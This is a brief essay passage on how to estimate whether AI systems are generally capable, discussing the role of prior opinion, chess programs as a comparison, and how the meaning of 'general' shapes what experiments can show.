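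Opinion matters most in estimating how likely an achievement like the Riemann proof would be if an AI system had skill only on checkable problems. Nobody has a collection of AI systems known to have only this narrow skill, so nobody can count how many of them prove great theorems. Chess programs come closest, but people disagree about how closely they resemble a language model. An estimate can still be better or worse informed, and better experiments would make it matter less, because a result that is very unlikely under one explanation will outweigh most differences in starting opinion.

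Experiments alone cannot settle a disagreement about what "general" means. If it means able to do most of the difficult work that people are paid for, blind comparisons of AI and human work in enough professions would answer the question. If it means able to form new concepts as Einstein did, a model could win all of those comparisons and still not qualify.
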